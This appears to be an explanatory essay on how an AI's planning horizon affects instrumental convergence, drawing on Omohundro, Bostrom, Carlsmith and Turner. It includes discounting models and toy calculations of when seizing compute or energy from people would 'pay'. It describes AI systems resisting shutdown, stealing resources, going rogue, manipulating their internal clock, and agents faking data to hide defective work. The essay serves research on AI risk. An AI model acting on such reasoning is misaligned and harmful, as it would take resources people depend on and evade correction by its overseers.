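# Short planning horizons and AI competition with humans for energy and compute

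## The question and the argument behind it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final one. For example, a gambler and a monk who needs to repair a monastery roof have very different goals, but both can use money. Writers on AI risk apply the same idea to machines. Energy and compute (chips and the time on them) would help with nearly any goal an AI system might have. People need these resources too, so an AI with no hostility toward people might still take what they depend on.

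How worrying this is depends partly on the AI's planning horizon, which is how far ahead outcomes still affect its choices. Short versions of the argument leave that unspecified. Breaking into a data centre takes effort and risk at the start, and the benefits come later. An agent with a horizon of a century has time to benefit from almost anything it acquires, while one with a horizon of ten minutes may not have time to benefit from much. Philosophers such as J. Dmitri Gallow have used decision theory to examine whether the resource argument is sound at all. Whether it holds for an agent with a short horizon is a narrower question.

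"Want" and "care" are shorthand in this literature. For this argument, an AI system cares about an outcome if the outcome affects which action it selects, whether or not the system has feelings.

### The argument from resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) set out to show that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have a number of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk, Omohundro (2009) said that AIs will want space, time, free energy and matter because having more of these helps with almost any goal, and that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them.

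His example was a chess robot. He expected it to resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess when it is turned off. He also expected it to break into other machines and copy itself, and to steal resources, all for the sake of chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists the resources the robot would want, which are computational resources to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors.

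In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the instrumental convergence thesis more cautiously. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because people have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal.

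People pile up wealth largely for status, but Bostrom thought it entirely unwarranted to assume that an AI without a social life would be content with enough hardware to run its own mind. With mature technology, the AI could turn matter and energy into computers that run it faster and for longer, or into backup systems or defences, and such projects could use up more than one planet. Acquiring resources would also come to require very little effort, because a single self-copying space probe could start the colonization of a large part of the universe. An AI that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi would therefore have reason, in many situations, to gather unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats. Bostrom added in a note that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

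Bostrom was describing a superintelligent agent without serious rivals, and he named cases where acquiring resources is not worthwhile. An agent may lack the technology to get resources easily or to turn them into anything useful. It may face competitors of similar power, or arrive after others have taken everything within reach. An AI agent that runs on somebody else's servers seems closer to these exceptions than to his main case, though that could change as systems become more capable.

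### Where time enters

Neither author numbered the steps. Written out, the argument needs roughly these:

1. The AI has a final goal and selects actions by their expected effect on it. Time enters here, because a goal can reach into the far future or stop mattering when a task ends.
2. More energy or compute would help with that goal. Time enters again: the help must arrive while outcomes still count. A data centre that takes a week to break into is useless to an agent that stops caring tonight.
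3. The gain from the resource is larger than the cost of getting it. Costs mostly come first and gains later, so the AI must hold the resource for some minimum period, its payback time, before the gain covers the cost. The payback time has to fit inside the horizon.
4. People use the same energy and compute, and these are rival resources, meaning that one user cannot use them while another is using them. This step has no time condition of its own.
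5. Nothing in the AI's goal counts against harming those people. Again there is no time condition.
6. Taking the resource is better, by the AI's goal, than buying it, asking for it or making do without. Time enters here in an awkward way. Retaliation, lost trade and shutdown also tend to come later, so an agent with a short horizon may give them little weight.

If all six hold, the AI takes the resource and people lose it.

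Bostrom and Omohundro both mostly assumed a long future. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation explicitly started from a goal that "extends some way into the future". Omohundro (2008) counted the benefits of self-improvement over a system's "entire future", and thought them huge because they last forever. If only the next hour counts, the benefit is limited to what the improvement yields in the part of that hour left after making it.

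Two of Bostrom's examples might seem to support the argument for short-sighted agents, but one of them doesn't carry over from space to time. In that example, an AI that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet, still harvests the rest of the cosmos to build computers and defences for that region. It can bring matter home from a distant star, but an AI that cares only about a short stretch of time cannot bring next year's electricity back to today. The closest it can come is to borrow, or to run down a stock that would otherwise have lasted.

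His other example is an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain. So a modest target does not by itself limit acquisition. But if the AI has a five o'clock deadline and gives no weight to anything after it, it has no reason to check at six, even if it is still unsure of the count.

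### Reward, policy, episode and discounting

Much of the formal work on horizons uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The reward is the score at each step. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up the reward, or one task from start to finish.

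Suppose a courier on an electric bike earns a fixed sum per parcel. The pay is the reward, the shift is the episode, and the courier's habits (which streets to use, when to stop and charge the battery) make up the policy. Charging takes half an hour away from deliveries but makes the rest of the shift faster. This is worthwhile early in the shift but not twenty minutes before the end, because the faster riding would come after the shift, when it no longer adds to the reward.

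The end of an episode is a sharp edge. Discounting is a gradual fade: a reward loses weight with every step of delay. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and an agent that discounts tries to maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose one step is one delivery. With γ at 0.5, the pay for a parcel ten deliveries away counts for about a thousandth of its value. At 0.9 it counts for about a third, and at 0.99 for about nine tenths. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the sum comes to 1/(1 − γ), and a common rule of thumb treats that figure as the effective horizon: 10 steps at 0.9, 100 steps at 0.99. The length of a step matters as much as γ does. A hundred steps of one second is under two minutes, and a hundred steps of one day is more than three months.

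Bostrom considered discounting in two notes. He granted that an agent with a very high discount rate might decline to develop a technology, because the rate discourages investment, but he denied that discounting would make expansion stop at some date. The gains from a probe launched 100 million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but so is its cost, since the same factor shrinks both. This is correct about the launch date, but it leaves the delay between launch and harvest, which Bostrom put aside as "a constant factor". If the gain comes L steps after the cost, the agent multiplies the gain by an extra γ^L, where γ is its discount factor per step, whatever the launch date. With a small γ, that can make launching a probe not worthwhile at any date.

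This is harder to apply to real systems because reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system may end up pursuing something other than reward, over a different stretch of time. A system trained in one-hour episodes will not necessarily have a one-hour planning horizon.

### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, asked when an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek to gain and keep power in problematic ways that nobody intended. He thought people too often jump from "power would be useful to this AI" to "this AI will go after power", and he gave three sets of conditions for getting from the first claim to the second.

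Some conditions concern the AI's agency. It must be able to search over plans and choose between them, and this planning must drive its behaviour. It must be coherent enough to carry a plan through. Its search must also include rogue plans, which requires a good enough model of the world to recognise how power would be useful.

Others concern its objectives, which he calls motivations. Some of these must be about outcomes in the world, and the AI must care about those outcomes over a long enough period to both get power and use it. His example is a coding task with ten minutes left. Hacking into a lot of extra compute might help in principle, but there might not be time. He gives no fixed threshold, because the necessary period depends on how quickly the AI can acquire and use power. But he expects the worst cases, those involving large amounts of resources, to require a decent amount of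 patience, and the agents he has in mind for the rest of his series look more than about a month ahead.

The remaining conditions concern incentives. Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option, using the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of succeeding, which would leave her with about $10 million and a life on the run. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. An AI's decision depends on the same four factors, unless it could take over the world very easily and by many routes. In that case the last two would hardly matter, and even a slight use for power might be enough to make going rogue the better option.

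Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had made a related point about AIs that could plausibly, but not certainly, threaten humanity. A lower chance of winning also weakens an AI's motive to fight, because the motive depends on how conflict compares with cooperation. The value of cooperation usually builds up over time, so an AI's planning horizon affects its incentives as well as its objectives.

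Carlsmith expected AI companies to build systems that meet the agency conditions, since a good artificial employee would meet most of them. He was less sure about the planning horizon. He saw no strong commercial case for AIs that optimize over unlimited time, and he noted that many useful tasks are short. Other tasks are longer, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

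### Three senses of "horizon"

In Carlsmith's list, an AI's ability to plan comes under agency, and the period of time it cares about comes under motivation. Using "horizon" for both tends to obscure the difference, and the word also has a third use.

A system's planning horizon, as defined above, is how far ahead it cares, and "short-sighted" and "far-sighted" refer to this. How far ahead it can plan is a matter of skill, and depends on how well it predicts the results of its actions and how many steps it can string together before errors ruin the plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled human, and a model may need only minutes for a job that takes an engineer a day.

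An agent may be able to handle long tasks without caring about outcomes far in the future. An actuary may forecast pensions forty years ahead and save nothing for her own retirement. An AI system might finish week-long software projects while making each choice to get the next test to pass. A rising METR time horizon is therefore evidence of growing ability, but little direct evidence of how far ahead a system cares.

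Bostrom gives a reason to expect the separation to hold at any level of intelligence. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, and a goal's time horizon is part of the goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at finding ways to achieve his goals. An AI that cared about nothing beyond the next ten minutes could be just as clever. Bostrom claims only that such combinations are possible in principle, not that they are easy to build.

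### Three possible answers

One answer is that a short planning horizon removes an AI's motive to compete with humans for energy or compute. Seizing these resources takes effort now and brings benefits later, and an agent that doesn't care what happens after its horizon has no reason to make that effort. The argument assumes that the benefits would arrive after the horizon ends and that the horizon stays short.

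Another view is that a short horizon only limits an agent to resources that pay back quickly. Some resources, such as an idle processor on the same network, pay back almost at once, so an agent with a horizon of an hour would still have reason to take them. On this view, a short horizon gives less protection as AI systems get faster at taking and using resources.

The remaining answer is that a short horizon removes the reasons for restraint as well as the motive to invest. Fear of punishment, concern for reputation and hope of future trade all depend on caring about what comes later. An AI without that concern would not build a power station, but it would also have no reason to leave fuel for anyone else unless its goal included their welfare or the penalty for taking the fuel came quickly.

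## How a planning horizon decides whether seizing resources pays

An AI with a "ten-minute horizon" that starts a task at three o'clock might care about nothing that happens after ten past three. It might instead care, at every moment, about the next ten minutes. Or its concern might fade gradually, with most of it gone after ten minutes. These agents can make different choices when given the same chance to seize a resource.

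### Models of a limited horizon

In all of these models, the agent weights the reward at each future step, adds up the weighted rewards and chooses the plan with the largest total. The models differ only in the weights, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares the common choices.

With a fixed end date, an agent gives every step before the end a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0. The courier whose pay stops with the shift has this kind of horizon. Such an agent is time-consistent, meaning it never drops a plan merely because time has passed. But somebody has to know the end date in advance.

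A moving window gives the next H steps weight 1 and all later steps weight 0, and it moves forward with the agent. Lattimore and Hutter showed that this can go badly wrong. In their example, an agent can stop and collect a reward or carry on for nothing. Stopping at once yields 1/2, stopping one step later yields 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and carries on. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4, and carries on again. The same happens at every step, so it never collects anything. If it knew how its window would move, it could treat its later selves as opponents in a game and settle for 1/2 or 2/3. Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth and so have a moving window, but Lattimore and Hutter thought serious trouble of this kind was rare in practice, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

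Geometric discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight γ^t. In the stopping example, an agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps, then takes the 3/4 and stops. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among rules where the weight depends only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only one that is time-consistent. The discount can also represent a risk of death. An agent that has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and cares about nothing afterwards, behaves as if γ were 0.99.

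An agent's effective horizon is usually given as 1/(1 − γ) steps, but the agent still gives weight to rewards beyond it. At γ = 0.9, this horizon is 10 steps, and about 35% of the total weight falls on later steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more carefully, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a share ε of the total weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. By this definition, covering 99% of the weight at γ = 0.9 takes 44 steps.

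Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, objected that 1/(1 − γ) is itself an arbitrary time scale, and described discounting rules under which the horizon grows with the agent's age. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a simulation of such an agent. It ignored a delayed reward at first, so an early test would have shown it to be short-sighted, but it later began to collect the reward and then kept to the far-sighted policy.

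Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward delayed by time t by 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means less patience. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example with κ = 1 and t in days. On Monday, an agent considers a choice it will face on Tuesday, between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. Seen from Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth its full value and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

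An agent can change its mind like this without malfunctioning. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives hyperbolic discounting by assuming that an agent faces a constant risk of losing the reward but doesn't know how large the risk is. The longer the reward survives, the lower the risk probably is, so the weight the agent gives the reward falls quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows.

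Economists call an agent "naive" if it doesn't foresee its own changes of mind and "sophisticated" if it does. Miller and Yampolskiy thought a sophisticated AI might rewrite its discounting so that its later self kept to the plan, or restrict what its later self could do, even by leaving it with less intelligence and fewer resources. Weakening its later self in this way would be an exception to the usual expectation that an AI will want its future self to be as powerful as possible.

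### Caring far ahead without seeing far ahead

Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking use the discount factor γ to measure how far-sighted an agent is. He distinguishes discounting, where an agent cares less about later outcomes, from limited look-ahead, where it can only work out the consequences of its next few moves, however far ahead it cares. He notes that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent with limited look-ahead.

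A chess player who can calculate four moves ahead usually cannot see the checkmate, but still prefers to be a rook up because a rook tends to help later. An AI might likewise take an idle processor without a definite plan for it, whereas an agent with a small discount factor γ would value the processor mainly for what it could do soon.

The rule of thumb has limits. If a seizure takes ten moves and brings no benefit until the tenth, an agent that sees four moves ahead won't find it unless the early moves also look like progress. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that discounting agents may seek power, and that greedier ones tend to seek short-term power.

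Engineers sometimes make an agent plan over a shorter horizon than the one they want it to care about. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers agents that plan with a world model learned from limited data. The model's errors build up over long plans, so planning with a smaller discount factor can produce better results even when judged by the larger one. The paper bounds the loss for small random worlds with ten states and a true discount factor (γ) of 0.99. With fewer than 50,000 samples, the bound was lowest when the agent planned only for the immediate reward. With more than 900,000, it was lowest when the agent planned with the full 0.99. An AI that passes up a long-term investment may therefore not care about the long term, or it may just have a poor model. In the latter case, better data would lengthen its plans without changing its goal.

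Altered rewards can also make a planner with a small γ act far-sightedly. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) describes a method that learns such rewards, so that an agent maximizing them over a short horizon also does well on the original long-run total. The method improved performance at every discount factor where the learning algorithm worked, though the altered rewards were harder to learn as γ fell. (The unaided algorithm did best at a γ of about 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, and failed above that.) If the altered reward rewarded an agent for holding compute, the agent could gather compute for a distant purpose while looking only a few steps ahead. A low γ in a system's code is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour unless one also knows what it is rewarded for.

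### A payback calculation

The following toy model is not from a published paper, and its numbers are invented. An agent earns 1 per step. It can instead spend k steps seizing a resource, earning nothing during those steps and 1 + g per step afterwards. In this first version, the seizure always succeeds and nobody responds to it.

Suppose the agent cares about exactly H steps. If it works normally it earns H, and if it seizes the resource it earns (H − k)(1 + g). Seizing pays if

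H > k(1 + g)/g

The right-hand side equals k + k/g. The agent spends k steps on the seizure, giving up k units of reward, and then needs k/g steps to recover them at g units per step.

Under geometric discounting over an endless future, working normally is worth 1/(1 − γ). Seizing multiplies that value by 1 + g but delays all of it by k steps, so seizing pays if

γ^k(1 + g) > 1

Now suppose the attempt succeeds with probability p and the agent never earns anything again if it fails. Then p(1 + g) replaces 1 + g in both comparisons. The condition for a fixed end becomes H > k·p(1 + g)/(p(1 + g) − 1), and the condition for discounting becomes γ^k·p(1 + g) > 1.

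| Steps to seize (k) | Gain in income (g) | Chance of success (p) | H must exceed | γ must exceed | 1/(1 − γ) at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (income doubles) | 1 | 20 | 0.933 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.1 (income rises by a tenth) | 1 | 110 | 0.991 | 105 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.960 | 25 |

If p(1 + g) is 1 or less, seizing resources doesn't pay, however long the agent's planning horizon is. An agent that would double its income (g = 1) needs a better than 50% chance of success, and one that would gain a tenth (g = 0.1) needs a chance above about 91%.

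An agent with a fixed horizon of 15 steps would decline every ten-step seizure in the table but accept the one-step seizure. Its horizon is short only relative to the time needed to seize a resource and recover the resources used to seize it. Carlsmith's coding task with ten minutes left is an example of a horizon that is short in this sense. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he called the assumption of a long enough horizon a weak point in the classic arguments.

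In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith also considered an AI that cares only about its reward within the current episode. He argued that if no takeover could succeed in under six months, such an AI would have no incentive to attempt one or help with one when its episode is shorter than that. It might expose other AIs' plans if that earned it more reward. But he warned that anyone who takes comfort from this has to make sure the time limit really holds. In the toy model, the limit also has to stay below the necessary horizon as k, g and p improve. For example, a new tool that cuts ten steps to one lowers that horizon from 20 steps to 2.

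Experiments with simple learning agents show how much the useful horizon depends on the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained agents with different discount factors in grid worlds and compared the rewards the agents collected. An effective horizon of about 16 steps worked best when 40 small rewards lay in two fairly tight clusters, and 32 steps worked best when the rewards were more scattered. In a world of four rooms, with one large reward that vanished after a time limit, 128 steps worked best and horizons below about 32 did much worse. These agents weren't seizing resources from anyone, but they faced the same trade-off between distance and delay.

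### The shape of the horizon also matters

A fixed end and a gradual fade have different effects when the prize is very large, though the table makes them look roughly interchangeable. If a seizure takes ten steps and the agent stops caring after ten, no prize can make the seizure worthwhile, because the agent places no value on using the resource afterwards. With discounting, a large enough prize always can. At γ = 0.9, which has an effective horizon of ten steps, a ten-step seizure is worthwhile if it multiplies the agent's income by more than about 2.9. At γ = 0.5, the multiple must be more than 1,024. Breaking into a single server would be unlikely to increase income that much, but gaining control of a large data centre might, for an agent that starts with a single chip.

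A moving window creates a different problem when opportunities repeat. Suppose an agent always cares about only the next three steps, and can spend any step either working or doubling its income. If it works for all three steps, it earns three times its current income. If it doubles first and then works twice, it earns four times its current income, so it doubles. At the next step it faces the same choice with twice the income, so it doubles again. It could go on acquiring forever without earning anything, even though it never looks more than three steps ahead.

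No real resource doubles forever, but an agent could plausibly find several acquisitions in a row that require few resources, and each would only need to recover those resources within the window. The short window limits the size of each step but not the total. If the end date were fixed, the agent would stop doubling before then and use what it had.

Hyperbolic discounting has nearly the opposite effect on the ten-step seizure that doubles income. With weights of 1/(1 + t) and an endless future, the seizure is always worth making eventually, because the weights beyond any given step add up to infinity. But by its present weights, the agent does best to keep working and begin nine or ten steps from now, and when that time comes, the best starting point is again nine or ten steps away. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee that it will keep changing its plan, would intend to seize the resource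 but never start. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and so have a reason to commit itself in advance.

### Steps, minutes and machine speed

The thresholds are measured in steps, and a step can take any length of time. Suppose an agent has a deadline in one hour and is considering the seizure that requires a horizon of more than 20 steps. If each step takes ten minutes, the agent has only six steps, so it leaves the resource alone. With the same goal and deadline but one-minute steps, it has sixty, and seizing the resource is worthwhile.

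If the horizon is a discount factor per step, speeding up the agent does not change whether seizing resources pays, provided the seizure still takes ten steps. At γ = 0.9, the agent declines to seize them whether a step takes a minute or a millisecond. Machine speed therefore weakens the protection of a short horizon only if the horizon is fixed in clock time, as when people set a deadline or plan to switch a system off at midnight.

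Some evidence shows how quickly AI agents work, though none of it comes from attempts to seize resources. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares agents and people on the same tasks in areas such as data analysis, engineering and writing. The agents delivered results 88.3% faster and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. If "88.3% faster" means 88.3% less time, an agent does ten hours of human work in about 70 minutes. But the agents' work was worse, and they often hid its defects by making up data. In the toy model, the agents' speed would make k much smaller in clock time, but their worse work might also make p smaller.

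Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, measured one model at about 91 output tokens (pieces of text) per second and about 139,000 tokens per task. Running its tools took about 3.1 minutes per task, or 12% of the total, so a task took roughly 26 minutes, most of it spent generating text. If the model generated text twice as fast, a task would take about 15 minutes. Agents working on stolen compute might get faster in this way.

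An agent breaks even sooner on resources it can acquire quickly, and some delays can't be shortened. A cloud customer can rent a processor within minutes and pay by the hour, and an agent that got hold of the customer's account could rent one just as quickly. If the agent stopped its other work for ten minutes to do this and then doubled its output, it would break even twenty minutes after starting. A power plant takes years to build. If building one took the agent five years and also doubled its output, it would break even after ten years. Taking over an existing plant would be quicker, but the agent would still need fuel, maintenance and chips to connect to it. An AI with a horizon of a day therefore has a much stronger motive to go after rented compute, or electricity that already reaches a socket, than to build or capture a power station.

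Running faster can make slow assets less attractive to an agent that discounts future rewards at each step. Suppose the agent has a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step and must wait one day for a delivery of chips. At one hour per step, the day takes 24 steps and the benefit keeps about 79% of its value. At one minute per step, it takes 1,440 steps and less than a millionth of the value is left. As such an agent got faster, it would value heavy industry less, but it would value anything that sped up along with it just as much as before.

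In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith reported Carl Shulman's worry that an AI might manipulate whatever measure of time its designers chose, for example by stopping and starting its internal clock. An agent that could pause its clock during a seizure would make k very small by its own count. Carlsmith also thought short-sighted agents were more likely to give up power once they were done with it. This seems right for an agent with a fixed end date and a rented server. It is less clear for an agent with a moving window, because whenever the agent checks, the server may still be useful for the next hour.

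### What the calculation leaves out

The toy agent has to stop working while it seizes the resource, but an AI that can run several copies of itself might not. If it lost only a tenth of its normal income during those ten steps, the horizon it needed would fall from 20 steps to 11, and the γ it needed would fall from 0.933 to about 0.787. An agent with a fixed end would still need more than ten steps, because the seizure itself takes ten.

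The comparison also ignores legitimate ways of getting the same resource, although Carlsmith insists that what matters is the AI's best alternative to going rogue. Suppose the agent could rent the resource immediately for 0.1 per step, leaving it with 1.9, while stealing it would bring in 2 per step after a ten-step delay. Stealing would then be better only with a horizon of more than 200 steps, ten times the original figure, or a γ above about 0.995. Cheap legal access might therefore do a lot to deter short-sighted agents from stealing. It deters very patient agents less, because they would save the rent for longer.

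In the toy model, an agent that fails to seize resources earns nothing afterward, so a 10% chance of doubling its income would not justify an attempt over any horizon. If it instead lost only the ten steps spent on the attempt and then went back to earning 1 per step, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile over a long enough horizon. At 10%, that horizon would have to be longer than 110 steps.

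The calculation also treats γ as fixed. If γ stands for the chance of surviving each step, the agent may be able to change it, and small changes in the risk of shutdown can matter as much as the size of the gain. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) raises the possibility, for reinforcement learning in general, that the risk depends on what the agent does as well as on its surroundings. An agent with a 10% chance of being switched off at each step would decline the ten-step seizure that doubles its income. But if holding the resource cut that risk to below about 7%, perhaps because the agent could keep copies elsewhere, the seizure would be worthwhile. For an agent with a starting risk of 5%, the seizure is worthwhile if the risk stays the same, but not if the theft raises it to more than about 6%.

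The toy model also omits any later penalty for taking the resource, and it omits the people who lose it. Samiei and colleagues give a simple case with a delayed loss. An agent can take 10 immediately, or it can wait, receive 50 and then lose 50. In their table of discount factors, agents with γ of 0.2 or less took the 10 because they gave too little weight to the later 50. Agents with γ from 0.3 to 0.7 went for the 50. Agents with γ of 0.8 or more took the 10 because they gave enough weight to the loss. If the loss were a punishment for theft, the agents in the middle range would be the most likely to steal, because they would value the later gain but give too little weight to the punishment after it.

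## What the mathematical results say about discounting

The payback calculation followed one agent with a known income and a known prize. Instrumental convergence is a claim about many agents whose goals nobody knows in advance, so testing it mathematically requires a way to average over goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides one. Some of its theorems cover every discount factor, from the most short-sighted agent to the most patient. But the theorems mostly establish whether agents tend to seek power or avoid it, and a short horizon mainly changes the strength of that tendency.

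### Random goals in a small world

Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. The agent collects a state's reward each time it visits that state. It knows all the states and transition probabilities and always acts optimally, meaning that it earns the largest possible discounted sum of rewards.

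Their main example has a starting state with three exits. One leads to a state that the agent can never leave, which represents shutdown. Another leads to a room on the right, where the agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. The third leads to a similar room on the left, where the agent can stay in only one of the two states and must leave the other at the next step.

Any of these exits could be the best one, depending on the reward function. An agent rewarded only for being in the shutdown state, for example, will go straight there. Turner and colleagues therefore ask which exit is best for most reward functions. They define "most" by shuffling the rewards in a reward function among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for any initial reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour that action as favour the alternative.

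In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives an example in which the shutdown state is worth 3, two states on the left are worth 2, two on the right are worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. An agent with these values shuts itself down. If the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s, the agent goes to the right-hand room instead.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues measure how well placed an agent is in a given state by how much it could earn from there on average, across many possible goals. They call this measure POWER:

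POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward an agent can get from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per future step. Without this factor, POWER would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

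Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ, because the agent gets one random reward forever. POWER is 2/3 inside the right-hand room, because the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

In the left-hand room, POWER depends on the horizon. In the state where the agent can stay, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead can choose between two next states in either room, so the rooms are equally good for it. A patient agent does worse in the left-hand room, because if it prefers the state where it can't stay, it can be there only every other step.

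### What holds at which discount factor

The result that covers every γ from 0 to 1 concerns actions that leave the agent more options. Suppose the paths available after one action include a copy of all the paths available after another, with the same shape but different states. Then, for most reward functions in the sense above, the action with more paths leads to at least as much POWER. It is also at least as likely to be optimal, provided the agent can't reach the same states by some other action.

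"At least as much" allows a tie, but ties are impossible when γ is strictly between 0 and 1, the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the larger set contains options that the smaller one lacks. An option counts only if it is the single best one for some reward function. So even an agent with γ = 0.01 leans towards keeping its options open, though the theorem doesn't specify by how much.

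Turner and colleagues treat γ = 0 as the limit when γ shrinks. In this limit the tie can return, because the agent moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward, regardless of how many states it could reach from there. In their main example each exit leads to one neighbouring state, so with independent rewards each of the three exits, including shutdown, is best a third of the time.

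The strongest results are for γ = 1, where the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, either in one state forever or in a repeating pattern. Such agents tend to head for the part of the world with more of these possible endings, and tend not to finish in any particular single state, such as shutdown. In one example, the agent could stay forever in any of eleven states, one of which is shutdown. If rewards are independent, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions.

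Turner and colleagues add that this fraction stays the same however complex the action needed to prevent shutdown. This holds only for a perfectly patient agent, for which any finite delay is negligible relative to an endless future. At a fixed γ below 1, a long enough delay can make preventing shutdown worthless.

Some of these results also hold for agents that are very patient but not perfectly so. POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does when γ is close enough to 1. Similarly, if rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, an action that is strictly more likely than another to be optimal at γ = 1 is also more likely to be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the world, particularly on how long the agent has to wait for its options.

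None of these theorems is about energy or compute. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but only for γ near 1. They cautioned that trained systems rarely act optimally and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world.

### A shutdown state and a hub

A smaller example, which is not from the paper, makes the size of the effect easier to see. An agent has two actions. One leads to a shutdown state, where it stays forever. The other leads to a hub, from which it must move at the next step to one of three end states, where it also stays forever. The rewards for these five states are independent and uniform on [0, 1].

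Let S be the reward in the shutdown state, h the reward in the hub, and M the highest of the three rewards in the end states. From the moment the agent arrives, shutdown is worth

S + γS + γ²S + … = S/(1 − γ)

and the hub is worth

h + γM + γ²M + … = h + γM/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that avoiding shutdown is better if

(1 − γ)h + γM > S.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of h and M, so it lies between 0 and 1. Because S is uniform on [0, 1], the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal is therefore the average of the left-hand side. On average h is 1/2, and M, as the largest of three random numbers, is 3/4. The result is

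(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 0.5 + 0.25γ.

The chance of avoiding shutdown is 52.5% at γ = 0.1 and 74.75% at γ = 0.99. The tendency to avoid shutdown weakens smoothly as γ falls, with no threshold at which it disappears. The payback calculation had a threshold because all the rewards were known. Many individual agents here have one too. For example, if shutdown is worth 0.6 per step, the hub 0.2 and the best end state 0.8, the agent avoids shutdown only if γ is above 2/3. Other rewards give other thresholds, and averaging over all of them makes the chance rise linearly with γ.

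The reward functions fall into four groups:

- For 45% of them, both the hub and the best end state pay more than shutdown. These agents avoid shutdown at any γ.
- For 20%, shutdown pays more than either, so the agents shut down at any γ.
- For 30%, the hub pays less than shutdown but the best end state pays more. These agents avoid shutdown only if they are patient enough.
- For the remaining 5% it is the other way round. Short-sighted agents go to the hub for its immediate reward, and patient ones shut down.

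A short horizon therefore changes what the agent does in at most 35% of cases. It removes the tendency to favour having more options later, but half of the most short-sighted agents still avoid shutdown because the next state happens to give more reward than shutdown does.

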